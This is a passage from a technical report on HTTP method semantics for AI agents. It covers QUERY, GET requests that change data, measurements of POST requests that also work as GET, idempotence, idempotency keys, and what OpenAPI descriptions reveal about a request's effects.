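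### QUERY, a safe method with a body

QUERY moves the signal to the request. A client that wants to find events with certain guests would send:

```
QUERY /events
Content-Type: application/json

{"guests": ["ana", "raj"], "from": "2026-10-01", "to": "2026-12-31"}
```

The body holds the question, as with POST, but the method states that it is only a question. Reschke and colleagues compare the three methods on several points, of which these matter most to an agent:

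| | GET | QUERY | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Idempotent | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Usual place for the question | Address | Body | Body |
| What a stored response may answer | Later GET and HEAD requests | Later QUERY requests with matching content | Later GET and HEAD requests only |

QUERY's promise is worded a little more narrowly than GET's. A QUERY request is safe "with regard to the target resource", so the client expects no change to the calendar, but the server may create new resources. For example, it might store the results at a temporary address so that the client can fetch them again with GET. This would rarely be a problem for an agent, though it might be if the results were sensitive.

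A harder problem arises when the body of a QUERY request is written in a language that can also express changes. One of the example formats that Reschke and colleagues use is SQL, which can delete rows as easily as find them. The standard defines QUERY as a request to process the content in a safe manner, so the server should refuse a deletion, but a careless developer might pass the text straight to the database. Like GET, QUERY declares that a request is safe but does not enforce it, so a host that approves every QUERY request without reading it would miss the deletion.

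The QUERY method is very new. The IETF's record for *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) lists RFC 10008 as a Proposed Standard published on June 15, 2026. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), QUERY is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010. By September 2026, Rust's `http` library had merged support, and several other projects, including .NET and the Java framework Quarkus, were tracking the work. InfoQ expects adoption to take years. Google's Gary Illyes said in August that Search would support the method as the "ecosystem catches up", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Will Eventually Support HTTP QUERY Method* (2026).

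Browser scripts can already send QUERY requests, but Wright (2026) pointed out that browsers convert `get` to capitals and leave `query` in lower case. Because method names are case-sensitive, a server may not recognise `query`. Browsers also restrict QUERY more than GET. Before a script on one site can send a QUERY request to another, the browser has to send a preliminary request to check that the other server allows it.

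An agent can check whether a service supports QUERY by looking for the `Accept-Query` response header, which lists the formats a resource accepts. An older server should return an error if the agent tries the method. For the next few years, though, most services will probably keep using POST for long searches. RFC 9110 allows a client to repeat a POST request automatically if it knows, by design or configuration, that the request is safe for that resource. A host could apply the same rule to approvals and allow `POST /events/search` without one if the service documents it as read-only.

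## How often web services break the GET promise

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which prefetched links. Two days later, the software company 37signals warned on its blog, Signal v. Noise, that customers of Backpack, its online organiser, were finding pages missing. According to the post, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), the accelerator followed every link, including links that deleted things. Some sites used a script to ask "Are you sure?" before a deletion, but the accelerator requested the link's address without running the script.

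Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few customers had also complained of deleted accounts, and that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. One web programmer could not use his email because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. A commenter on the 37signals post said the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from his company's database. Others could not reproduce the problem. One tested pages with delete links and lost nothing, and another found that the accelerator fetched a link only after he held the mouse over it for about half a second.

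Google had expected some links to be dangerous. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark, because a link that deletes something usually has an identifier after the question mark. She accepted that this assumption might be wrong. A link such as `/events/7/delete` has no question mark, so the accelerator would not skip it under this rule.

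Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletions should use buttons rather than links, but he thought Google had to deal with websites as they were. His colleague David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, demanded in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* that Google withdraw the program. He pointed out that the HTTP standard of the time used only "SHOULD NOT" for GET requests that do anything except retrieve, which allows exceptions for good reasons. Many developers thought a login was a good reason, because crawlers could not get past it and a person would be clicking the links. Bicking agreed in *Breaking the Web We Have*, citing the developer Simon Willison's remark that "shouldn't" does not mean "can't". According to a commenter who quoted an update to Willison's post, Willison soon changed his mind because a hostile page can make a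 logged-in user's browser send a dangerous GET request. The current standard leaves less room for exceptions, since it uses MUST for addresses that name an unsafe action.

Heinemeier Hansson's critics also reminded him that ordinary crawlers had already followed "revert" links on Instiki, a wiki program, and undone people's edits. Another commenter said that deleting by GET had become standard Rails style, even though Rails made it fairly easy to use POST. A developer who disagreed with the critics replied that, without scripts, using POST would mean filling a page with forms.

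One commenter on the 37signals post described a less obvious breach. In systems he had built, opening a record to edit it also locked it, so nobody else could edit it. A prefetcher would lock every record linked from the page. An AI agent that opened 50 customer records to summarise them could lock them all, even though none of the links was labelled as making a change.

### Mail scanners and unsubscribe links

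Bulk emails often carry a `List-Unsubscribe` header with an address for leaving the mailing list. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that anti-spam software often fetches every address in an email's headers. The software can therefore trigger an unsubscribe through the header as easily as through a link in the message body.

The usual remedy, a page with a confirmation button, breaks the unsubscribe buttons built into email programs, because the program can't complete the page for the user (Certified Senders Alliance, *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header*, 2017). Senders care about this because readers who can't easily leave a list tend to report its messages as spam.

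Levine and Herkula's standard, RFC 8058, uses the HTTP method to separate the two cases. The sender adds a second header announcing that the address supports one-click removal. The same address then does two things:

- A GET request opens the page with the button.
- A POST request with the body `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click` removes the reader at once.

A scanner that fetches the unsubscribe address by GET therefore changes nothing, and an email program can unsubscribe the reader without displaying a page. The program must have the reader's consent before it sends the POST request, and the request must not carry cookies. The email's sender must not respond to the request with a redirect, because many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GET requests. The reader might then see a confirmation page and stay on the list.

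The standard covers only senders who add the second header, so an agent can't assume that other senders' unsubscribe links are safe to open. The older remedy, a confirmation page, relied on automated software ignoring the button. An AI agent can read the page and press the button, so the page protects the user only if the agent knows that it needs permission first.

### Sending POST requests as GET

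These cases say little about how common the problem is, since nobody writes a blog post about a GET request that changed nothing. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, carried out the first large measurement of a related fault, in which a server accepts by GET what its own pages send by POST. They tested the 10,000 highest-ranked sites on Tranco, a list of popular websites, in four steps:

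1. A crawler opened up to ten pages of each site in a real browser, filled in forms with harmless values, clicked buttons and recorded the POST requests that resulted.
2. A program moved each request's parameters from the body to the address and sent the request again as GET.
3. As a control, it also sent a GET request to the same address without any parameters.
4. It compared both responses with the response to the original POST request.

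Suppose a calendar's search form sends `day=tuesday` to `POST /events/search`. The program would try `GET /events/search?day=tuesday` and `GET /events/search`. If the first returned Tuesday's events and the second returned an error, the server must have read the parameter from the address. If all three responses looked the same, the server might be sending the same page regardless of the input.

Two responses matched if they had the same status code and a structural similarity of at least 95 percent. For web pages, the program compared only the sequence of HTML tags and ignored the text.

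| Did the converted GET match the POST? | Did the GET without parameters match? | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1,228 (8.6%) |
| Yes | Yes | 1,782 (12.5%) |
| No | Yes | 242 (1.7%) |
| No | No | 10,992 (77.2%) |

Only the first row is good evidence that GET and POST are interchangeable. Without the control, the researchers would have counted 3,010 requests instead of 1,228. They checked 30 requests from the first row by hand and agreed with the program every time. With only 30 checks, the error rate could still be almost 10 percent, but the method appears sound.

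The headline figure depends on the denominator:

| Population | Interchangeable | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites tested | 407 | 10,000 | 4.1% |
| Sites where the crawler recorded a POST request | 407 | 3,200 | 12.7% |
| Sites where the program could resend one as GET | 407 | 2,734 | 14.9% |
| Routes (roughly, endpoints) it resent | 646 | 8,291 | 7.8% |
| Individual requests it resent | 1,228 | 14,244 | 8.6% |

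The 4.1 percent figure understates how common the fault is, because the crawler recorded no POST requests on more than two thirds of the sites. The 7.8 percent figure for routes is more useful to an agent's developer, because it gives the chance that a POST route of the kind the crawler could reach also works by GET.

But none of these percentages is a false-safe rate, because an equivalent response doesn't prove that anything changed, and a search may properly accept both methods. A keyword-based classifier labelled 379 of the 1,228 interchangeable requests as search or filtering and 186 as analytics or tracking. It gave 387 a label that might matter for security, such as authentication or account settings, but the researchers warn that some of these may be login redirects, error pages or misclassifications.

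The crawler also never logged in, so it missed the pages behind logins, where the accelerator had done its damage. To avoid harming live sites, the researchers discarded logouts, file uploads, and requests whose address contained words suggesting a destructive action. This removed many of the requests that would be most dangerous if they also worked by GET.

The biggest difference is the sample. Golinelli and colleagues started from POST requests and created GET requests from them that the sites may never have offered, whereas a false-safe rate for GET would be the share of a site's own GET endpoints that change something. An agent that follows a site's links and documentation would seldom send one of these created requests by accident, though an attacker could put one in a link for the agent to open.

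The researchers found some evidence that this would work. Many sites put a secret value, called an anti-forgery token, in their forms so they can reject requests forged by another site. Of 115 interchangeable requests that carried something like a token, seven, on two sites, failed by POST but succeeded by GET when the token was wrong or missing. Another 78 succeeded by both methods. In a separate test, 136 of the 1,228 converted requests had responses that a cache could store at their ordinary address, so later visitors might get a stored copy. The researchers did not confirm a state change in any of these cases.

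### How one piece of code comes to answer both methods

A site becomes interchangeable in this way when two conditions hold. The same code has to handle both GET and POST, and it has to accept parameters from either the address or the body. In plain PHP, a common language for websites, both are true unless the developer prevents it. A developer might write a file called `delete.php` like this:

```
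$id = $_REQUEST['id'];
delete_event($id);
```

The site's page has a form that sends the event's identifier to `delete.php` by POST, so deletion appears to require POST. But PHP runs the file for any method, and the script reads the identifier from `$_REQUEST`, which combines parameters from the address with those from the body. Opening `delete.php?id=7` therefore deletes event 7. The developer never decided to allow deletion by GET and may not know it works.

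Golinelli and colleagues compared how common frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, handle the two conditions:

| Framework | Does the same code accept GET and POST by default? | Does it combine address and body parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PHP | Yes | Yes |
| Spring MVC | Yes, with a generic mapping | Form data only |
| ASP.NET Core | Yes, with a generic route | Partly |
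| Django | Yes | No |
| Laravel, Rails | No | Yes |
| Flask | No | Form data only |

Rails now requires developers to specify when an action accepts both GET and POST, whereas Django accepts both unless the developer restricts the method. A GET request can therefore run the code for a Django page that deletes an event, but that code won't find the event's identifier if it looks in the request body. If the identifier is in the path, as in `/events/7/delete`, the GET request can delete the event.

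Software between the client and the application can also change a request's method. The web server nginx, for example, has a setting that does this before forwarding the request.

Occasionally a published standard is at fault. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets standards for geographic data, publishes the Web Processing Service standard for running calculations on a remote server. Version 1.0.0 has three operations: `getCapabilities` lists what a server can do, `describeProcess` explains one calculation, and `execute` runs it. A client can send each by GET or POST. In *Assessment of OGC Web Processing Services for REST principles*, Granell, Díaz and colleagues (2012) object that allowing `execute` by GET violates GET's safety, because `execute` may change the server's state. They also object to sending the two descriptive operations by POST, which hides that they only read data.

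Many of these calculations, such as finding the area of a field, are probably harmless, but an agent can't identify the harmless ones from the HTTP method. It has to read the operation's name in the address or the body and then find out what the calculation does.

Other standards reserve GET for operations without side effects. Under the draft rules for sending GraphQL over HTTP, a server may accept queries by GET but must not execute mutations sent by GET. SPARQL, a query language for linked data, allows GET or POST for queries but only POST for updates. In OData, another standard for data services, clients call functions, which must have no side effects, with GET, and actions, which may have them, with POST. An agent that recognises one of these standards can judge whether a request has side effects better than it could from the method alone, if the server follows the rules.

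### How many changes use GET

*The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2022) examined how well browsers' `SameSite=Lax` rule protects users, given that it still lets browsers send cookies when a user follows a link from another site. The study's crawler visited 42,571 addresses on 922 of the 1,000 most popular sites and collected every form that contained an anti-forgery token, on the assumption that developers add tokens to forms that change something. Of the 6,951 forms collected, 721 (about 10.3 percent) used GET.

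A token is only indirect evidence of a change, so Khodayari and Pellegrino tested 264 of the GET requests and found seven, on four sites, that an attacker could forge. Their working attacks deleted users' drawings on Pixiv and created or removed investment portfolios on Investing.com, among other things, so these requests did change something. The other 257 may have done so too, since a server can check a GET request's token correctly and still delete a drawing when its owner sends the request.

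Khodayari and Pellegrino also took 602 POST requests from forms with tokens and resent them as GET, as Golinelli and colleagues did later. An attacker could forge nine of them (1.5 percent), on six sites, to edit a user's watchlist on IMDb, create or remove alerts on Meetup and modify invoices on PayPal, among other actions. The later study's rate was much higher, at 8.6 percent, but the two are hard to compare because Khodayari and Pellegrino counted only requests that an attacker could exploit, while Golinelli and colleagues counted any matching response.

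*A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* (Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) used requests that people had labelled by hand, mostly from sites where they had logged in. Of 991 state-changing requests, 126 (12.7 percent) used GET. In the larger of the study's two datasets, about 30 percent of these GET requests were logouts.

The 10.3 and 12.7 percent figures are encouragingly close. But Khodayari and Pellegrino's own check, which gave about 13 percent, used the same public dataset that supplied most of Compagna and colleagues' requests, so those two results aren't independent.

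These percentages also give the share of state-changing endpoints that use GET, but an agent about to send a GET request needs the share of GET endpoints that change something. Suppose a calendar service has 200 GET endpoints, two of which change something, and 18 other endpoints that change something by POST or DELETE. Then 10 percent of the endpoints that change something use GET, but only 1 percent of the GET endpoints change something. The agent can't work out the second figure from the first without knowing how many GET endpoints there are.

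Compagna and colleagues' larger dataset allows a rough estimate of the second kind. It has 6,204 requests from 51 sites, and 924 of them change something: 121 by GET and 803 by other methods. If all the remaining requests used GET, there would be 5,401 GET requests in total, so at least 2.2 percent or so of GET requests changed something. Excluding logouts lowers this minimum to about 1.6 percent. The true share in this sample is probably higher, because some of the harmless requests probably used POST.

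This estimate is fragile. The dataset's creators searched each site by hand for sensitive operations in 2017, so they probably found more changes than an ordinary visitor would. The estimate also counts requests rather than endpoints. Khodayari and Pellegrino give a very different size for the same dataset, 58,828 requests from 60 sites, perhaps because their copy included the images and scripts that pages load automatically. Out of that total, 121 requests would be only about 0.2 percent. The smaller total seems more relevant because an agent rarely has to decide whether to load an image, but the tenfold difference shows how much the result depends on what researchers count as a GET request.

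Surveys of API design give a more favourable but less precise picture. They usually judge services against REST, a design style that gives each resource its own address and uses HTTP methods according to their meaning. *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability* (Bogner, Kotstein and Pfaff, 2023) summarises a study by Rodríguez and colleagues (2016), who ran 18 automatic tests on more than 78 gigabytes of web traffic. Most of the APIs they found reached the level at which a service uses different methods for different operations. This suggests that methods usually carry some meaning in APIs, but a service can reach that level overall and still have a GET endpoint that deletes something.

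Developers seem to accept the rule. Kotstein and Bogner asked industry practitioners to rate 82 design rules, and the practitioners gave only 45 of them medium or high importance. Bogner and colleagues then chose rules for their experiment from those the practitioners considered very important. The chosen rules included that GET must retrieve something and that developers must not use GET or POST to do another method's job. Most breaches today are therefore more likely to come from accident, old code or permissive frameworks than from the kind of deliberate choice that 37signals defended in 2005.

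### Reads that use POST

The opposite error, using POST for a request that only reads data, is easier to find. Golinelli and colleagues' crawler recorded 21,280 POST requests, and their classifier labelled 5,104 of them (24 percent) as search or filtering, the largest category.

This is also only an approximate false-alarm rate. The classifier relied on clues such as words in the address, parameter names and the page title, so it could label a request "search" even if the request also saved the search to the user's history. The filter that removed risky requests makes harmless ones look more common than they are. On the other hand, some reads probably ended up in other categories. The classifier put 14 percent of the requests under "API or RPC" (remote procedure call, which means running an operation on another computer). This group could include GraphQL queries, since GraphQL servers must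 accept queries by POST.

Analytics requests, another 16 percent, are harder to classify. They report what the visitor did on the page, so they store something on the server. Most visitors wouldn't care about that change, but some would object on privacy grounds.

Some services use POST for every read. Bogner and colleagues describe older designs, such as those based on SOAP and XML-RPC, in which clients send every request by POST to a single address and name the operation in the body. On such a service, a host can't tell a search from a deletion by the method. If it treats every POST request as a possible change, it will ask the user to approve each one, and a user who has approved 50 searches in a row may well approve the deletion that follows without reading it.

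### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures the share of GET endpoints that change something their callers care about. Researchers have counted how many POST requests also work when sent as GET, and how many changes use GET. The 2.2 percent estimate comes from one old sample collected for another purpose.

A direct measurement would need a test copy of each service and a logged-in account. Researchers would record the account's state, send one GET request, and record the state again. They would also need a control of the same length in which they sent nothing, because scheduled jobs and other users can change the data too. Emails, charges and other effects outside the service would need separate checks, because comparing its own records would miss them.

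Researchers can't easily do this on live websites, because a single undetected deletion could harm a real user. Golinelli and colleagues avoided this risk by staying logged out and discarding requests that looked dangerous. An agent working in a customer's account has neither safeguard, and the false-safe rate is least known in the logged-in parts of the web.

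## Idempotence: what may be repeated

Networks lose messages, and an agent that gets no reply has to decide whether to send its request again. Repeating a request that only reads data does no harm, but whether an agent can safely repeat one that changes something depends on whether the operation is idempotent. In mathematics, a function *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*. For a web service, *s* is the state of the server and *f* is the change that a specific request makes to it.

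Setting an account's balance is idempotent, but depositing money into it isn't. If the account holds 40 euros, a request to set the balance to 100 leaves 100 euros whether it runs once or twice. A request to deposit 100 leaves 140 euros if it runs once and 240 if it runs twice.

*Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (Sahin and Arcuri, 2026) compares two endpoints to show when developers may use PUT. `PUT /accounts/{id}/balance` is fine if it sets the balance, but a `PUT /accounts/{id}/deposit` that adds money would be a catastrophic fault. Any software between the client and the server may repeat a PUT request, so the server could receive two deposits when the client sent one.

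### What HTTP means by the same effect

RFC 9110 calls a method idempotent if several identical requests have the same "intended effect on the server" as one. PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods qualify. POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be idempotent, as MDN's *Idempotent* notes, though a particular request may be. The method alone doesn't show whether it is. For example, a PATCH request that sets an event's title to "Budget" has the same result when repeated, while one that adds an entry to the end of a list may not.

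The word "intended" leaves the server some freedom, as "essentially" does in the definition of a safe method. A server may log every copy of a request, or save a new revision each time, and the method still counts as idempotent. Suppose `PUT /events/7` moves a meeting and the service emails the guests whenever it receives that request. The client asked only for the move, so a second email when the request is repeated arguably doesn't break the rule. An agent should therefore rely on idempotence for the record it is changing, but not for any messages the request triggers.

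The responses to repeated requests may also differ. When an agent deletes event 7, the server might return status 204, which means success with nothing more to report. If the agent repeats the request, it might get 404, "not found", although some servers return 204 again. The event is gone in either case. An agent that never saw the first response could misread the 404 as meaning it had the wrong identifier, look for a similar event and delete that too.

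Whether an agent can safely repeat a request to create a record often depends on who chooses the record's identifier. Under RFC 9110, a service that picks the new record's address should use POST, so sending `POST /events` twice usually creates two meetings. If the service lets the client choose the address, `PUT /events/budget-review` creates the meeting the first time and replaces it with an identical one the second time.

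### Changes that come between two copies

The equation assumes that nothing else happens between the first request and the second. On a shared calendar, something often does:

1. The agent sends a PUT request that moves a meeting to Tuesday. The server moves it, but the response gets lost.
2. A colleague moves the meeting to Thursday.
3. The agent repeats its request, and the meeting goes back to Tuesday.

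If *g* is the colleague's change, the retry produces *f*(*g*(*f*(*s*))). Idempotence doesn't guarantee that this equals *g*(*f*(*s*)), the state the colleague left. A late retry can destroy something that didn't exist when the agent sent the original request. If an agent deletes `/files/plan.txt` and a colleague then uploads a new file under that name, a second DELETE removes the colleague's file.

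HTTP lets a client prevent this by naming the version it means to change. A server can label each version of a resource with an entity tag, which the client sends back in an `If-Match` header. Suppose the meeting had the tag "a" when the agent read it. The agent sends `If-Match: "a"` with its PUT request, and the server must refuse the change if the current version has a different tag. By the time of the retry, the tag has changed, so the server can return status 412, "precondition failed", and the meeting stays on Thursday.

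The agent would get the same refusal even if no colleague had interfered, because its own first request also changed the tag. RFC 9110 therefore allows the server to report success when the requested change seems to be in place already. This is risky when clients make similar changes at the same time. If two agents both read a counter at 5 and write 6, the server may report success to both, although the counter rose by only one. After a 412, the agent should read the record again before deciding what to do.

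### A harmless retry of a harmful call

A read-only operation leaves the state unchanged, so *f*(*s*) = *s*. An idempotent operation may change the state on the first call, but a second call changes nothing further, so *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). An agent can therefore retry an idempotent call without adding to its effect, though the first call may still be a mistake.

DELETE is the standard example of a request that is idempotent but can still do harm. If an agent deletes the wrong calendar, a second DELETE request does no further damage, but a host that automatically approved every idempotent request would have approved the first one. The same caution applies to `idempotentHint`, the MCP field in which a tool's author can declare that repeated calls have no additional effect.

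The DELETE method also doesn't show whether anyone can recover the calendar. RFC 9110 defines DELETE as removing the association between an address and what it led to, so the server may destroy the underlying data or keep it.

Idempotence makes changes harder to undo. If an idempotent operation *f* changes a state *s*, then *s* and *f*(*s*) are different states, but *f* turns both into *f*(*s*), so nobody can tell from the result alone which one came before. For example, after an agent sets an account's balance to 100 euros, the earlier balance might have been 40 euros or already 100. Undoing an idempotent change therefore requires a record of the earlier state.

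An agent can sometimes learn from the response to a PUT request whether the resource already existed. The server must return status 201 if the request created the resource, and 200 or 204 if it replaced an existing one. An agent can usually undo a creation by deleting the resource, but deleting it after a replacement would leave the user without the previous version.

Idempotence is also separate from commutativity. Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order, so that *f*(*g*(*s*)) = *g*(*f*(*s*)). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that adding to a number commutes but isn't idempotent, while deletion is idempotent but doesn't commute. Deposits of 100 and 50 euros add 150 in either order, but if one request sets the balance to 100 and another sets it to 50, the later request determines the balance. Commutativity is a property of a pair of operations,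 and it can depend on the state. Two withdrawals of 60 euros commute if the account holds 200, but if it holds 100 and can't go negative, only the first to arrive succeeds.

An agent that sends several requests in parallel needs them to commute. An agent that retries a request after a delay ideally needs the request to be idempotent and to commute with any change made in the meantime. If *f* is such a request, *g* is the intervening change and *s* is the initial state, then *f*(*g*(*f*(*s*))) = *g*(*f*(*f*(*s*))) = *g*(*f*(*s*)), so the late retry changes nothing. The meeting went back to Tuesday because the agent's move and the colleague's move don't commute.

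### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent sends `POST /payments` to pay a 100-euro invoice and gets no response within 30 seconds. It cannot tell from this alone whether the request never arrived, the server took the money but the response was lost, or the server is still working.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* treats "unknown" as a state of the agent's software and not of the world, since the payment either happened or didn't. The paper identifies three risky reactions, each of which amounts to a bet on what happened:

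| What the agent does | If the first payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the payment again | The invoice is paid twice | The invoice is paid once |
| Assumes success and moves on | The invoice is paid once | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Sends a refund to cancel the payment | The refund cancels the payment | The agent refunds money that nobody paid |

Traditional transaction systems treat doubt about an operation's outcome as temporary, because the participants run a recovery protocol that settles it. An outside payment service runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service provides a way to find out, such as an endpoint that reports a payment's status or a way to repeat the request without paying again.

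The agent could instead list recent payments and pay again only if the first one is missing. This works if the request never arrived or the server has finished with it. If the server is still processing the request, the first payment may go through after the agent has checked, and the agent then pays twice.

A double charge can also happen without the agent deciding to repeat the request. RFC 9110 forbids proxies, which relay requests, from automatically retrying requests that are not idempotent. It only advises clients against doing so, unless they know that the request is idempotent or that the server never applied the original. The previous standard was stricter. According to a draft on retries by Nottingham, a co-author of RFC 9110, it forbade user agents to retry such a request unless they had some way of knowing what repeating it would do. In another version of the draft, he warned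 that readers might wrongly take the old wording as a guarantee that software never retries POST automatically.

F7502, a user of the HTTP client library Resty, reported that the library was retrying requests regardless of method, and that a repeated POST caused problems in the user's system. An agent built on such a library might truthfully report that it paid once, even though the library had sent a second payment.

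### Idempotency keys

A service can make a payment repeatable by asking the client to label it. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way of doing this:

1. The client generates a unique key for the payment, preferably a long random identifier.
2. It sends the POST request with the key in an `Idempotency-Key` header.
3. The server looks up the key. If the key is new, the server makes the payment and keeps the key with the result.
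4. If the response gets lost, the client sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The server recognises the key and returns the stored result without taking any more money.

If the retry arrives while the server is still processing the first request, the server should return status 409, "conflict". This handles the case in which the agent's check of recent payments failed. The server should return 400 if a required key is missing, and 422 if a key is reused with different content. To detect different content, the server can store a fingerprint of the request, calculated from all or some of its fields.

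The key works by adding something to the server's state. Let *b* be the balance of the account that receives the money, and *K* the set of keys the server has already seen. A payment of 100 with the key *k* then does the following:

```
(b, K)  →  (b + 100, K ∪ {k})    if k is not in K
(b, K)  →  (b, K)                if k is in K
```

If the balance starts at 40 and the server has recorded no keys, the first request raises the balance to 140 and the second leaves it there. A client that wants to pay twice uses two keys. The method also preserves changes made between the two requests. If someone withdraws 30 before the retry, the balance stays at 110, because the server has already recorded *k* and does nothing. A repeated PUT request that set the balance to 140 would have erased the withdrawal.

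This protection fails if the server has deleted an old key, because a retry with that key would count as a new payment. Jena and Dalal therefore ask services to publish how long they keep keys. The server also has to record the key and the payment together. If it charges the customer and crashes before storing the key, the retry charges the customer again.

An agent's language model may also change a request when retrying it. If it rewords the payment's description, a server that fingerprints the whole request will refuse the retry. If it makes up a new idempotency key, the server will treat the retry as a second payment. The host should therefore generate the key, save it with the exact request before sending anything, and resend both unchanged. Letting the model choose the key is also a security risk, since a short key such as `payment-1` is easy to guess. Jena and Dalal warn that attackers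 could use guessed keys to fetch other clients' stored responses.

If the first attempt ended in an error, such as a declined card, a retry with the same key should return the stored error. An agent that has fixed the problem would need a new key to try again. It should first confirm that the original attempt failed, because a new key removes the protection against paying twice.

Payment companies already use idempotency keys. Jena and Dalal based their proposal partly on the documentation of PayPal and Stripe, and they list Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the companies that use a header named `Idempotency-Key`. PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, while Square recommends an `idempotency_key` field in the request body. An agent that knows Stripe's header can't assume it works elsewhere, because a service that doesn't recognise the header may ignore it and charge the customer twice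 if the agent repeats the request.

The proposal has not become a standard. *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2020) appeared as a draft in November 2020, and an IETF working group later took it up. The latest version, from October 2025, expired on April 18, 2026, according to the IETF's record of the draft. An agent therefore has to check each service's documentation to learn whether it accepts keys, what it calls them and how long it keeps them.

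### Nine tests on 36 services

Sahin and Arcuri tested how well real services follow HTTP's rules for making changes. They used EvoMaster, a fuzzer (a program that tests software by generating requests and looking for faults). Fuzzers for web services mostly look for server errors, but a PUT request that makes a second deposit when repeated produces no error. Sahin and Arcuri therefore added nine tests that build on requests the fuzzer has already found to work.

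To test DELETE, for example, the program reads a record, deletes it and reads it again. If all three requests succeed, DELETE did not remove the record. To test whether PUT is idempotent, the program sends the same PUT request twice, reads the result after each and compares the two results.

To test the program, Sahin and Arcuri built nine small services, each with one planted fault. It found every fault in every run. They then ran it on 36 open-source services with about 1,490 endpoints, five times each for an hour per run. They report 166 faults, all checked by hand, though the averages below add up to about 164.

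| What the test looks for | Average faults per run | Services affected |
|---|---|---|
| The server's list of allowed methods differs from the API description | 133.0 | 14 |
| DELETE reports success but the record remains | 13.4 | 3 |
| PUT replaces only part of a record | 9.9 | 9 |
| Repeating a PUT request changes something further | 4.6 | 1 |
| The address given in a response leads nowhere | 1.2 | 2 |
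| Two identical PUT requests both report creating the record | 0.8 | 1 |
| PUT reports creating a record that already existed | 0.8 | 1 |
| A failed PUT or PATCH changes something anyway | 0 | 0 |
| PATCH changes fields that the client left out | 0 | 0 |

The first row has the highest count partly because its test is so easy to run. The program sends one OPTIONS request per path and compares the `Allow` header with the service's API description, so it doesn't need to find a working request first. One service accounts for 67 of the 133 mismatches, even though the fuzzer successfully called less than 4 percent of its endpoints. A mismatch means either the description or the server's list is wrong about which methods exist, but it doesn't show that any method does something it shouldn't.

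The DELETE faults are unusual in that the operation does less than its method implies, which would mislead an agent. If a customer asked an agent to erase personal data, the agent could report success while the data stayed readable. A record can also remain after a DELETE request without any fault, because RFC 9110 lets a server return status 202 if it has accepted the deletion but not yet carried it out. An agent that gets a 202 should check again later.

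Incomplete replacement is the most widespread fault in what a method does. A PUT request should replace the whole record, so a correct server clears any optional fields the client left out. If an agent sends an event's new time without its guest list, for example, the server should remove the guests. A server with this fault might keep them, which would help an agent that omitted the list by mistake but not one that meant to clear it. An agent that wants to change one field by PUT should send the new value along with everything else it read.

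If a service wrongly returns 201 (Created) for a record that already existed, an agent that trusts the response may later delete the record to undo its change. Both faults of this kind were in the same service.

The non-idempotent PUT requests were all in a service called tracking-system. Its endpoint `PUT /app/api/assignments/update` adds a new assignment to a list with every request, even if the requests are identical. An agent would have little reason to suspect this, since both the method and the word "update" suggest a change to something that already exists. If a proxy repeats a request after a dropped connection, as HTTP allows for PUT, the list gains a duplicate with no indication to the client. Sahin and Arcuri had encountered this kind of fault in their own work and describe it as hard to debug because it might appear only once in thousands of requests.

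The test would miss other versions of the fault. To avoid false reports caused by timestamps, it compares only numbers, true-or-false values and the lengths of lists. A PUT request that added a sentence to a note or sent another email each time it was repeated would pass.

Another reason the counts are probably too low is that most of the tests need a successful request to start from, and on average the fuzzer got one from only 65 percent of a service's endpoints. Sahin and Arcuri don't report how many PUT and DELETE endpoints they tested, so readers can't calculate a failure rate for either method from these counts. Finding non-idempotent PUT requests in one service out of 36 shows that the fault exists in real code, but a larger share of services may have it.

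None of the nine tests checked whether GET is safe, although Sahin and Arcuri had come across services that created records in response to GET. When their own program shortens a sequence of requests before building a new test, it therefore keeps the earlier GET requests, in case a later request depends on something one of them changed.

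## What API descriptions say about effects

Many services publish a machine-readable description of their endpoints, so an agent can often study them before calling any. The usual format for HTTP services is OpenAPI. According to the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.1*, a proper description lets a program use a service without access to its source code or documentation and "removes guesswork in calling a service". This is mostly true of the form of a request, such as its address, parameters and their types, but an agent usually still has to do some guessing about the request's effects.

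### An entry for `sync`

Suppose the calendar service describes its least clear operation, `sync`, like this:

```yaml
/sync:
  post:
    operationId: syncCalendar
    summary: Syncs the calendar
    deprecated: false
    security:
      - calendar_auth: [read:events, write:events]
    requestBody:
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            properties:
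              notifyUrl: { type: string }
    responses:
      '202':
        description: Sync started
    callbacks:
      syncFinished:
        '{$request.body#/notifyUrl}':
          post:
            summary: Reports that the sync has finished
```

| Field | What an agent can infer about effects |
|---|---|
| `post` | Very little, because developers use POST for searches as well as changes |
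| `operationId`, `summary` | Only what the word "sync" suggests |
| `security` | The operation can probably change events, because callers need permission to do so |
| `responses` | The work goes on after the response, so a list of events fetched at once may be out of date |
| `callbacks` | The service may later send a request to an address that the caller supplied |
| `deprecated` | Nothing, except that the author still supports the operation |

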